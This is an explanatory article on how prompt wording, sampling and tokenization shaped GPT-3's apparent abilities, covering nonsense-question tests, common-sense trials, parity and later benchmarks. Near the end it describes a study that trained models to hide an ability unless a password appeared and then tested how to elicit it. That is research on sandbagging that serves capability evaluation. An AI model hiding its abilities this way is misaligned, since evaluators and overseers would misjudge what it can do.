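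The API also had a "best of" setting, which generated several completions and returned the one with the highest likelihood. Branwen set it as high as 20 for difficult questions, where it could filter out unlucky draws, but it often made poetry worse by favouring memorised text. For example, if GPT-3 gave each token of a memorised line a probability of 0.9 and each token of an original line 0.2 (invented figures), then over ten tokens the memorised line would have a log probability of about −1.1 and the original one about −16.1. If even one of the 20 completions is a famous poem, "best of" will pick it. Branwen could not get a new version of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" under any settings, even after he edited in new lines about the sword bouncing off the monster. He got the best results by sampling single completions at a high temperature until the poem had several distinctive lines, and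 only then raising "best of" to about five.

Log probabilities helped Gwern diagnose failures. Very negative values within the prompt meant that its wording was unusual for GPT-3, and a sudden drop partway through a completion showed where it went wrong. For a question, he could compare the probabilities of the possible answers instead of relying on one random sample. He did this with parity, the task of telling whether a string of binary digits has an odd or even number of ones. However many solved examples he added, GPT-3 gave 0 and 1 almost equal probabilities, so it had learned nothing from the examples. About half of the sampled answers would have been right by chance, so if he had looked only at those, he might have thought GPT-3 was starting to learn.

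### Four usual causes of error

Branwen blamed most of GPT-3's mistakes on one of four things, and ruled these out before he considered whether language models lacked an ability altogether:

- **Short context.** In a long story the beginning dropped out of the 2,048-token window, and GPT-3 could no longer keep to it.
- **A poor prompt.** The text did not make the wanted continuation likely, as with the Hemingway reviews.
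- **Random sampling.** GPT-3 might give the right answer the highest probability and still produce a wrong one, because the software drew an unlikely token. Every later token then had to follow from the mistake.
- **Byte-pair encoding (BPE).** The tokens hid the letters or digits that the task depended on.

This checklist is useful for getting a prompt to work but less so for finding a model's limits, since there is always another prompt to try. Branwen accepted this and held that sampling could prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence.

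BPE was the least obvious of the four. GPT-3 receives each token as a number from its vocabulary, and that number doesn't show how the token is spelled. Branwen gave the example of "10", which can be encoded as the single token 940 or as tokens 16 and 15, for "1" and "0". Longer numbers can be split in many more ways. A child adding two numbers lines up the digits in columns, but GPT-3 may receive one number as a single token and the other as two or three uneven pieces.

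Branwen saw the effect when he gave GPT-3 a sum from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, 34957 plus 70764. GPT-3 answered 71492 instead of 105721. When Branwen wrote the numbers with commas, as 34,957 and 70,764, GPT-3 often got the sum right. The commas split each number into groups of at most three digits, which BPE encodes much more consistently. Matt Brockman tested thousands of sums and found that commas improved accuracy several times over. Branwen acknowledged that commas might also help because people who write out sums in prose tend to use them. Either way, the low scores without commas had understated what GPT-3 could do.

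GPT-3's main problem with poetry was rhyme. Two words can rhyme perfectly and have no tokens in common, so GPT-3 had to learn from indirect evidence which words sound alike. It had the same problem with puns. Branwen asked it how a vampire starts a letter, a joke whose answer is "Tomb it may concern", and got "Dear blood." GPT-3 correctly produced a vampiric greeting, but it missed the similar sounds of "tomb" and "whom". When asked what is brown, hairy and wears sunglasses, it replied "A sun-bear!", which works as a joke because it depends on meaning rather than sound.

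The evidence that BPE caused the bad rhymes is weaker than the evidence that it caused arithmetic errors. Branwen tried spacing out the letters and adding phonetic spellings, but neither produced fluent rhyme, although spaces helped with anagrams. He concluded that the damage happened in training and that no prompt could repair it, and he predicted that larger models would rhyme only slightly better. He later accepted that scale could partly solve the problem, because larger models memorise more pairs of rhyming words.

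### The prompt as a program

Branwen argued that writing prompts for GPT-3 was a new kind of programming, which he called prompt programming. With ordinary software, a programmer has to work out exactly how to do a task, and earlier neural networks needed solved examples. GPT-3 users instead described what they wanted, and the prompt became "a 'program' which programs GPT-3 to do new things". He admitted that this felt less like writing code than like teaching a trick to a brilliant cat, which sometimes performs it perfectly and sometimes does something else.

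A rival name, prompt engineering, was already in use by September. The blog post *Knock knock; Who's there?* (2020) explained that many of the first GPT-3 apps relied on a prompt found by trial and error. Its example prompt listed the sights of New York, Taipei and San Francisco and ended with a blank where an app could insert another city, much as a program passes a value to a function. For Madrid, GPT-3 returned the Gran Vía and the Santiago Bernabéu stadium, but also Torre Tagle, which is a palace in Lima, and Toledo, which is another city.

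Branwen also thought that GPT-3 learned as it read a prompt. He called this "runtime learning", after the programmer's term for the time when a program is running. The network's weights stay fixed, but the numbers it computes from them, layer by layer, depend on the text in the window. Branwen regarded these temporary numbers as the real model, built afresh for each prompt. He compared the weights to a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run.

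Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from a prompt or recognised old ones. Branwen's term suggests learning, but most of his experiments fit recognition at least as well. GPT-3's training text almost certainly included parodies, Hemingway and Harry Potter, and Branwen remarked that the model had already learned most of what he would have fine-tuned it on. It learned nothing on the parity task, which required working out a rule from the examples.

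## Nonsense questions and prompts that allowed the model to object

GPT-3 answered nonsense questions, such as how many eyes the sun has, as readily as it answered questions about American presidents. In July 2020, people argued over whether this failure had the same kind of cause as the failure of Branwen's first Hemingway prompts, which looked more like the start of a review than the start of a parody.

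### Lacker's Turing test

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker acted as the judge but questioned only GPT-3. He used the prompt that OpenAI suggested for question answering, which contained five questions labelled "Q:" and their correct answers labelled "A:". The questions asked for life expectancy in the United States, the president in 1955 and his party, the president before George W. Bush, and the winner of the 1995 World Series. Lacker typed his own question underneath, and GPT-3 wrote the answer.

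GPT-3 did well on ordinary questions, answering that a giraffe has two eyes and correctly naming the player Capablanca beat to become world chess champion. It was less reliable on comparisons that people rarely write down, and answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Lacker then tried questions that no normal person would ask. To "How many eyes does the sun have?" GPT-3 replied, "The sun has one eye." To "How do you sporgle a morgle?" it replied, "You sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle." When he asked whether it understood these questions, it replied that it did.

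GPT-3 responded the same way to questions with false assumptions. It named Queen Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600 and the New York Yankees as winners of the 2021, 2022 and 2023 World Series, which had not yet been played. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 was not quite able to call a question nonsense or answer "I don't know." He also noted that his prompt contained no examples of nonsense and that a different prompt might do better.

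### Why the format invited an answer

Every question in Lacker's prompt was followed by a direct answer in a full sentence, never by an objection that the question was silly or an admission of not knowing. Most quizzes and FAQs on the web follow the same pattern, so the most likely text after another "A:" was another direct answer. Once GPT-3 had written "The sun has", a number of eyes was an easy way to finish the sentence, whatever the model had learned about the sun.

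Each bad answer also made another more likely, because Lacker asked his questions in sessions and each answer stayed in the text that GPT-3 read next. After GPT-3 said that a human foot has two eyes, for example, that text included a serious answer to an absurd question. A commenter made this point about a similar set of questions in 2022, under *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post by the LessWrong user rictic.

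### "Yo be real"

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied to Lacker on Twitter that "it's all about the prelude before the conversation". He added an introduction to Lacker's prompt that described a conversation between a human and "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real". He also added two examples of nonsense questions with that response. In Cammarata's view, GPT-3 was completing the text with its prediction of what the AI in the conversation would do, rather than trying to be right.

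Branwen called prompts like this "uncertainty prompts". He also tried a version in which each answer began with a confidence label, such as "remote" or "highly likely". One user found that when GPT-3 kept answering that it didn't know, starting the answer with "highly likely" got a sensible reply, though this might have been a fluke.

Arram Sabeti, who had compared the four story prompts, was surprised that Cammarata's prompt worked. Cammarata told him he had not tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Sabeti ran a longer test, which he published as *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). He set the temperature to zero and looked at the probabilities of the first token of each answer.

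Using Cammarata's prompt, Sabeti asked GPT-3 how many bonks are in a quoit. Lacker had asked the same question and got the answer "three". GPT-3 now gave "yo" a probability of 35.91% and "A", the second most likely option, 17.50%. When Sabeti typed the "A" himself, GPT-3 continued with the answer that a quoit has two bonks.

Sabeti read the 36% as a sign that the model was fairly sure. But other openings shared the remaining 47%, and some of them could also have led to an answer giving a number of bonks. At temperature zero, 36% was enough for GPT-3 to choose "yo", but at a temperature of 1 it would have begun with "yo" only about one time in three.

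For the main test Sabeti wrote a longer prompt, with eight sensible questions and five nonsense ones. The table gives his totals, except for the last row, which he left out of them:

| Kind of question | Example | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | Why do humans need to sleep? | 8 of 10 |
| Sensible but physically impossible | Can a bulldozer fit inside a breadbox? | 6 of 6 |
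| Sensible but unknowable | What did Cleopatra have for breakfast the day she met Caesar? | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | How much does red weigh? | 14 of 15 |
| Sensible rewrites of the prompt's own nonsense | Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows? | 2 of 8 |

"Sorted correctly" means only that GPT-3 answered a sensible question or rejected a nonsense one. The answer could still be wrong. For example, GPT-3 answered that a bulldozer fits inside a breadbox. Overall, it rejected 7 of 36 sensible questions (19%), including one asking for the address of San Francisco City Hall.

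GPT-3 got a perfect score on common facts only after Sabeti changed the prompt. It first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", and he noticed that both "How" questions in his prompt were nonsense. He added two sensible ones, about changing a tire and how a radio works. GPT-3 then answered the hard drive question, and "Yo" was no longer among the ten most likely tokens. Sabeti counted this answer as a success, although he had changed the prompt in response to that test question.

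The most damaging results are in the last row of the table. One nonsense question in the prompt was how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and GPT-3 then rejected three ordinary questions about rainbows in Hawaii. Another was where rocks learn to play piano, and GPT-3 also rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?" Counting these rewrites would raise the share of real questions rejected from 19% to 30%. Sabeti designed them to be difficult, so 30% is not a fair estimate for everyday questions either. But GPT-3 was clearly relying partly on the words and phrasing of the examples.

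### What the new prompt gave away

GPT-3's score of 14 out of 15 on the nonsense questions is less impressive than it looks, because nine of them were random characters, invented words or jumbled real words, such as "Can you sneeze carpet jingle?" A program could catch most of these by rejecting any question whose wording had a very low log probability. Only the other six, which attached a property to the wrong kind of thing, required much knowledge of the world. GPT-3 caught five of them and missed the one about the volume of a square. Sabeti used his own judgment to decide which of these six counted as nonsense. He admitted that "How many kidneys does a pencil have?" has a correct answer, zero, but gave GPT-3 credit for rejecting it.

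The prompt also warned GPT-3 to expect nonsense. Another commenter under rictic's post explained why this matters. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so before GPT-3 reads a question, the probability that it is nonsense might be 1 in 10,000. After the warning, it might be 1 in 3. Both figures are guesses, but Bayes' rule gives the amount of evidence the question itself must then supply. If $N$ means that a question is nonsense, $S$ that it is sensible, and $q$ is its wording, then

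$$\frac{P(N \mid q)}{P(S \mid q)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(q \mid N)}{P(q \mid S)}$$

Suppose GPT-3 objects once the probability that a question is nonsense reaches 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If that probability starts at 1 in 3, or odds of 1 to 2, the wording must be 8 times as likely in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. If it starts at 1 in 10,000, the wording must be about 40,000 times as likely. A crude clue, such as a mention of both Obama and prime numbers, might supply the factor of 8, but the commenter thought the factor of 40,000 would require a real grasp of the subject.

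This weakens Cammarata's reply but doesn't justify the harshest reading of Lacker's test. Lacker's prompt made GPT-3 more likely to answer and Cammarata's made it more likely to object, so neither prompt could show by itself what the model had learned about the sun or a quoit.

In 2022 rictic revived the idea of letting the model object, in response to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had argued in *The Economist* that GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions showed it understood nothing. *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* reproduces the prompt, in which rictic told GPT-3 to answer nonsense with "yo be real" but gave no examples.

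The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating usual questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. In his test, Davis (2022) allowed three responses: an answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question that the model couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. He gave one example of each and reported every question he asked.

GPT-3 responded "Yo be real" to the odd but clear question of whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It couldn't answer whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. When it did answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis judged that it distinguished the three categories better than chance but not reliably, and noted that his sample was very small.

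Commenters under rictic's post got mixed results too. One found that GPT-3 called a question about Warren Harding's great-grandparents nonsense. Another repeated the questions with "best of" set to 20, and GPT-3 mostly gave the sensible answer that there was no record. It still responded "Yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla. The sampling settings had therefore caused some of the errors, but results also varied enough between runs that a single transcript was weak evidence either way.

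### A preset that answered "Unknown"

OpenAI later used the same idea in a question-answering preset, a ready-made prompt that users could load. In the text that *Open AI Examples* reproduces, the prompt introduces "a highly intelligent question answering bot" that responds "Unknown" to nonsense, trickery or questions with no clear answer. Two of its seven solved examples get that response. One asks for the square root of banana, which is also in Sabeti's prompt, and the other asks how many squigs are in a bonk. The word "bonk" suggests that someone at OpenAI remembered Lacker's question about a quoit. Because "Unknown" covered both nonsense and missing answers, GPT-3 did not have to distinguish between them, which it had done badly in Sabeti's test.

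*TruthfulQA* (2021) measured the effect of such permission on a larger set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its standard prompt was a version of OpenAI's preset with "I have no comment" as the answer to the banana question. A second prompt, called "helpful", presented the answers as those of a Professor Smith, who was instructed to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

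With the Professor Smith prompt, the largest GPT-3 avoided false statements on 58% of questions, the best result of any model and prompt in the original tests. But *TruthfulQA* counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% for a human participant. Changing the prompt significantly affected how often GPT-3 avoided false statements, but not how often its answers were both true and informative. The prompts made GPT-3 decline more or less often without producing many more correct answers.

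GPT-3 also didn't always decline to answer the right questions. It claimed that crossing paths with a black cat brings bad luck, but declined to comment on a white cat. These percentages are lower than they would be for ordinary questions because the researchers had removed many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right.

### Later models and their confidence

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, commenters under rictic's post reported that it answered Hofstadter's examples correctly without a special prompt. Later models still struggled with harder nonsense. In *BSBench*, Erziev (2025) asked several models 40 impossible questions and found their performance far from perfect. Erziev suggested that telling a model it was the world's brightest programmer might make the problem worse, in which case Cammarata's choice of a "brilliant AI" as the character may have been risky.

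BullshitBench v2, a test by Peter Gostev, contains 100 nonsense questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Arena, a site that compares language models, published results in 2026 for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. GPT-4o-mini clearly rejected 2% of the questions, the lowest share, while GPT-5.4 rejected 48% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91%, the highest. Longer reasoning did not reliably help and made several model families worse. Arena suggests that training models to solve whatever problem they receive may teach them to construct an answer instead of questioning the problem.

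The scores depend partly on how a model phrases its objections. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* argues that the test rewards blunt refusal, and so confuses noticing nonsense with a style of responding to it. Results that Gostev published in May 2026 support this criticism, since GPT-5.5's chat version clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions but partly challenged another 39. Bluntness has some value to readers, though. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study with crowdworkers, found that people may mistake a model's correction for a neutral reply or even agreement.

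A more serious limitation is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) avoided this by including answerable questions in its test of a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model made up an answer 69.1% of the time on 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist, and wrongly declined only 0.7% of the time on 150 answerable questions. Three comparable models made up answers 42 to 62 percentage points less often, so small size alone does not explain the failure.

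On ordinary factual questions, the same on-device model's confidence was close to 100% almost regardless of whether it was right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that a model's confidence affects what it does, but this helps little if the confidence is misplaced. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) asked models from several families for an answer and a confidence score. The models consistently gave high scores to wrong answers and scores near zero when they declined or said they didn't know, so a low score mostly identified questions they had already declined to answer.

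## Marcus and Davis's common-sense questions and what a failure proves

In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 on everyday situations, such as getting a wide table through a narrow doorway, instead of nonsense. They concluded that it had only a dim sense of what its words meant. Gwern Branwen thought such tests proved much less, because the prompt might have caused a failure.

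### The 157 trials

For each item, Marcus and Davis wrote the opening of a short story or problem and let GPT-3 continue it. They made the items difficult on purpose, and the subjects were food and drink, physical objects, time, space, people's motives and keeping track of who was where. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so they first tried the items on AI Dungeon, which ran a modified version of the model. They dropped every item that got a reasonable continuation and kept no record of the dropped items. Many of the remaining items address the reader as "you" because AI Dungeon works best that way.

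Douglas Summers-Stay, a researcher at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who had access to the API, then ran the remaining items on GPT-3 itself. Marcus and Davis published all 157 trials in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, counting 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed continuations, which were nearly right or barely possible. Branwen summarized this as GPT-3 solving half of the questions that AI Dungeon had failed.

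Marcus and Davis called their own counts "essentially meaningless" because the items were not a representative sample of anything and included near-duplicates. The 45% figure is also a poor estimate of GPT-3's common sense because the filter removed every item that a related model had handled well. The counts do show that failure in AI Dungeon was a bad predictor of failure on GPT-3.

Six of the failures appeared in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In the first prompt, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add about a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine. You try sniffing it, but you have a bad cold and can't smell anything. You are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

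Marcus and Davis pointed out that Ocean Spray sells a drink made of cranberry and grape juice. They thought GPT-3 wrote about a death because such a phrase often follows sentences like the ones about the cold and the thirst. The story is odd if the grape juice is harmless, because writers seldom mention that a character can't smell a drink unless something is wrong with it.

But the full list contains the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice. In all three versions, at temperature zero, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital, and Marcus and Davis marked these as successes. Its continuations apparently depended on the structure of the story much more than on the liquid. If so, neither its success with bleach nor its failure with grape juice is much evidence about its knowledge of poisons.

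### One item, two settings

Summers-Stay ran nearly every item twice, once at temperature zero and once at 0.7 with some further adjustments that he preferred for his own work. Marcus and Davis gave only the combined totals, but they labelled each trial with its setting, so the results can be separated:

| Setting | Successes | Flawed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 48 | 5 | 29 |
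| Temperature 0.7 | 23 | 11 | 41 |

GPT-3 succeeded in 59% of trials at temperature zero and 31% at 0.7, partly because of how Marcus and Davis scored the answers. They did not penalize GPT-3 for repeating itself, as it often did at temperature zero, but they did penalize it for drifting off topic, as it tended to do at 0.7. In one item, a sack of potatoes lies on top of the flour you need for baking. GPT-3 correctly moved the potatoes but then added that someone had stolen the butter, so Marcus and Davis scored the trial as a failure.

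Summers-Stay ran 75 prompts at both settings. GPT-3 succeeded both times on 18 of them, at least once on 50, and not at all on 25. It therefore passes two thirds of these prompts if a single success is enough to prove ability, but less than a quarter if it has to succeed both times.

GPT-3 had succeeded at the other temperature setting on two of the six problems that MIT Technology Review printed as failures. In the printed version of the table problem, GPT-3 cut the door in half with a table saw. At temperature 0.7, it took the table apart. Another problem asked GPT-3 to explain why stirring lemonade with a cigarette was a bad idea. In the printed version, the cigarette kept falling on the floor, and the story turned into an account of the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. At temperature zero, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. The article linked to the full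 list but did not mention either success.

An even smaller change corrected GPT-3's answer to a problem about jury selection. Sixty potential jurors arrive, 38 are sent home, and the task is to work out how many are left. GPT-3's first output gave a jury of twelve and then got the numbers wrong. Marcus and Davis found an extra space at the end of the prompt, which changed how the text was split into tokens. Without the space, GPT-3 correctly answered 22.

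### Branwen's argument

Branwen claimed that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A prompt doesn't change GPT-3's weights, so a right answer that came from neither the prompt nor a lucky guess must draw on knowledge already in the weights. A wrong answer may mean that the knowledge is missing, but it can also come from a misleading prompt, awkward tokenization or an unlucky sample. Branwen compared this with giving a child an IQ test, which is hard to ace by accident but easy to fail on purpose. He thought the right question was whether any prompt works. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had made a similar point about software decades earlier, that testing can reveal bugs but can't prove that none are left.

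Marcus and Davis expected this defence and gave an example. They put the grape juice story under an introduction explaining that some of the following actions have serious consequences and others are "perfectly fine", and ended with two options, a dangerous mixture or a safe one. This time GPT-3 chose the safe one. They objected in MIT Technology Review that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. A person who doesn't know whether the drink is safe would get two answers from two prompts and have no way to choose.

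Marcus and Davis are right to distrust GPT-3, because a user can't rely on it for a fact it gives only in response to certain wordings, even if that fact is somewhere in its weights. But they also claimed that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more", and never infers anything about the world. Six bad continuations are far too few to support a claim about what the model lacks under every prompt. Branwen's argument answers that claim well, but it doesn't address the complaint about reliability.

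### When a success proves little

Branwen's argument depends on excluding luck, which is harder than it sounds. The rewritten grape juice question had two possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would get it right half the time. If a model guesses correctly with probability $p$ and a tester tries $k$ prompts, treated here as independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

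A model that guesses at random between two options has about a 97% chance of being right on at least one of five prompts. A tester who stops at the first success would therefore nearly always mistake guessing for ability.

Open-ended answers are harder to guess but can still mislead. In one item, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-3 correctly gave the total as seven. But it then said that a shelf of 15 trophies still held 15 after five were sold and one was added. In another item, a photograph shows Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, with Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928, and GPT-3 concluded that it was a fake. Marcus and Davis marked this as a success but warned against assuming that GPT-3 had compared the dates. A similar item about a group of composers supports their caution. At the higher temperature, GPT-3 dated that photograph to 1926, although the prompt said that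 one of the composers had died the year before.

A prompt can also give away some of the answer. One user in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a discussion on LessWrong, put questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2 to a fictional Stephen Hawking, who "answers your questions clearly and correctly". Asked how many cookies there are on two plates with one cookie each, Hawking replied, "Two, of course." The prompt describes the speaker but contains nothing about cookies, so the success counts in GPT-3's favour. The introduction to the grape juice question is a more doubtful case, because it includes a warning that some of the mixtures are harmless. If a prompt stated the whole answer, a success would show only that the model can copy.

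Selecting examples can favour the critics too. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, which Davis published in 2022, presents further failures and describes them as "somewhat cherry-picked". For a story about what two children, Chloe and Alexander, each know about a cat, Davis left out about ten runs in which GPT-3 gave the right answer. He disclosed this, but most people posting GPT-3 transcripts at the time didn't disclose such omissions, whether they admired the model or not.

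### Choosing prompts with the answers in hand

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho measured how much the choice of prompt matters. A few-shot prompt may contain only a handful of solved examples, but researchers often picked its wording by testing many versions on a much larger set of labelled examples. Those extra labels contributed to the score even though they weren't in the prompt, and someone with only a handful of examples couldn't have found the same prompt.

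Perez, Kiela and Cho tested how well a person could choose a prompt using only the handful of examples. They tried two methods. Cross-validation hides some of the examples, puts the rest in the prompt, and checks how well the model predicts the hidden ones. The other method, based on minimum description length, scores a prompt by how well the model predicts each example from the ones before it. On average, both methods were only slightly better than picking a prompt at random and far worse than choosing with the larger labelled set. They often picked a prompt that did worse than a random one. The researchers concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated what language models could do from a few examples.

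This largely confirms Marcus and Davis's point about not knowing in advance which wording will work. It weakens Branwen's argument less. If a prompt chosen with one set of labelled questions also does well on fresh questions, the model can do the task with that prompt. But the claim that the model needed only a few examples is exaggerated, because the person choosing the prompt needed many more.

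Another weakness of Branwen's argument is that it sets no limit on the search for a better prompt. If we took it literally, we could never conclude that GPT-3 lacks an ability. A tester can avoid this by fixing the effort in advance, say at 50 prompts or a week of work, and then scoring the best prompt on questions that weren't used to choose it. A failure would then mean that the ability is absent or takes more effort than that to bring out, which is a weaker conclusion than "GPT-3 can't do it" but can be tested.

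### Parity

Branwen did accept some negative results. The best example is his parity test, in which GPT-3 stayed at about even odds between "odd" and "even" no matter how many solved examples he added.

This is much better evidence than a single wrong answer. The probabilities rule out an unlucky sample, and they should have moved away from 50:50 with more examples if the model was slowly learning the rule. In another LessWrong discussion, *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*, one answer describes how its author tried to rule out tokenization problems by putting spaces between the digits. The probabilities stayed at about 50:50, and GPT-3 mostly copied the previous line.

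Parity is also likely to be difficult because changing any one digit changes the answer, so the model can't ignore any digit or use an approximate summary of the string. It must also produce its answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers, however long the string is.

Even so, the verdict has problems. The person who asked the LessWrong question wanted GPT-3 to output 1 for an even number of ones, but every example in the question follows the opposite rule, such as "11" paired with 0. A prompt that included both the instruction and the examples would have contradicted itself. This mistake is easy to make and hard to notice afterwards, but it may not have affected the result, since the answer doesn't give the exact prompt.

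A more important objection is that all these prompts required an immediate answer. The same LessWrong answer suggested that GPT-3 might manage parity if the prompt listed a series of steps, though it called this "somewhat cheating". One user then invented a notation for working through the digits in pairs and reported that GPT-3 almost got it right. Another had to explain how to calculate parity by counting the ones before GPT-3 could work through it, and it still got a little confused.

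The evidence therefore supports the claim that GPT-3 did not learn parity from examples when it had to answer in one step, but not the broader claim that it could not do parity. The word "cheating" is partly fair, because the user who writes out the steps has supplied the method. But GPT-3 still has to carry out the method, which is a different ability from discovering it.

### The questions in later models

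In May 2022 OpenAI's newest GPT-3 was text-davinci-002, which had extra training to follow instructions. Scott Alexander gave an updated GPT-3 the six prompts listed as failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* and reported in *My Bet* (2022) that it got 4.5 of them right. Its correct answers included removing the table's legs and saying that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. It still failed on a dialogue about buying Jack a top, suggesting that Jack would "like a bottom".

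Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander had retested only past failures, so he could have found improvement but not decline. They ran 80 items on text-davinci-002 and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, which they called a slight improvement. Some answers had become worse. For example, GPT-3 had given the correct number of frogs on the log in 2020, but text-davinci-002 incorrectly answered five.

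Their objection is sound because two of Alexander's six items had already succeeded at the other setting in 2020, so rerunning the old model might have produced part of his improvement. But Davis and Marcus's comparison understates the change, because their 2022 trials all used a temperature of 0.7, while about half of the 2020 trials used zero, where GPT-3 had done much better. Compared with the 2020 trials at 0.7, the success rate rose from 31% to 50%. This comparison is also rough because the other sampling settings differed and the two lists weren't identical, but it suggests more than a slight improvement.

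Not all the "failures" were clearly wrong. In one of the six, a defence lawyer has stained suit trousers and a clean, stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of language models, gave the same opening to 15 people. Six chose the bathing suit, seven chose trousers and two avoided the question. Many were obviously joking, but nothing in the prompt ruled that out. GPT-3's task was to continue a story, but Marcus and Davis graded its answer as if it were advice.

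After critics published their questions, readers also began to wonder whether OpenAI had corrected GPT-3's answers by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes how the economist Gary Smith repeated some questions that GPT-3 had answered badly in January, along with two from Marcus and Davis, and got sensible answers in March. He suspected that OpenAI's contractors were writing them. OpenAI denied employing anyone to edit generated answers, and Smith withdrew the claim. One commenter thought random sampling explained the change, and got several different answers by asking one of Smith's questions repeatedly. Alexander had guarded against hand-corrected answers by also trying a similar question for each item he retested.

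In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus wrote that the real question was what it means that he and Davis can break these systems, and what it means when the broken things get better. In a passage that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had probably risen, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. Alexander allowed that Marcus might still be right about the underlying problem. He doubted only that the failures were evidence for it, since the next model kept correcting them.

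Questions this simple no longer separate good models from bad, so testers have written harder questions. SimpleBench contains more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many with a trick. When it appeared in 2024, nine people averaged 83.7% and the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%. Much stronger models have come out since, so the remaining gap has probably closed.

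### How evaluators look for hidden abilities

Evaluators now use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance, and they treat too little of it as its own source of error. This matters most in safety tests, where a weak prompt can make a model look unable to help with something dangerous, and the developer may release it on that false assumption.

Nobody normally knows what a model could do with a perfect prompt. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Elicitation Game* by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They knew the ability was there, so they could check which methods brought it out without the password. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task it failed with the models that hid their ability most robustly, and only fine-tuning recovered it. They recommend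 fine-tuning wherever possible.

Those programming results clearly illustrate Branwen's argument, since the models had the ability but none of the prompts the researchers tried revealed it. They also suggest a stricter test than he could have run in 2020, when the API offered no fine-tuning. If a model still fails after fine-tuning on good examples of the task, the failure is much harder to blame on the prompt's wording. Success after fine-tuning is more ambiguous, because the training may have taught the model something new.

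## Arithmetic worked out in steps by a game character

In July 2020, AI Dungeon players found that GPT-3 could solve arithmetic problems it usually got wrong when answering immediately if they had a character in the game explain each step. GPT-3 also came closest to succeeding on the parity task when a user had it write out the steps.

### Holo, Lilly and a brute-force loop

Some of these players posted screenshots on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, Branwen's list of work on written-out reasoning, includes three such posts from 2020. In one, players talked to Holo, the "Wise Wolf" of the novel series *Spice and Wolf*. In another, Lilly, a student in the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, worked through arithmetic.

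The Twitter user KaryoKleptid posted two similar experiments on 17 July, also made in AI Dungeon. In the second, GPT-3 followed a brute-force loop, trying possible answers one after another and checking each. This suits a model that can check an answer more easily than it can find one. To find the square root of 529, for instance, it could multiply 21 by 21, then 22 by 22, then 23 by 23, and stop because the last product is 529.

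The character probably mattered too. Latitude had fine-tuned the game's model on adventure stories, which rarely contain bare sums. They are much more likely to include a patient, clever character who agrees to explain something and then does.

### Robertson's list of numbers

The fullest surviving dialogue from that summer is in Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020). Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, reducing the problem to a smaller version of itself. To sum 9, 3, 4 and 5, you remove the 9, add it to a running total, and do the same with the remaining numbers until the list is empty.

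Robertson first asked GPT-3 to devise the method. Its first procedure was muddled and started from an empty list. He asked how anyone could take an item from an empty list, and GPT-3 agreed that the program would crash. It then suggested keeping a running total, but described adding the total to itself. Later it proposed cutting the list in half, and then into three parts. Robertson rejected both ideas and pointed out that he needed only one item at a time.

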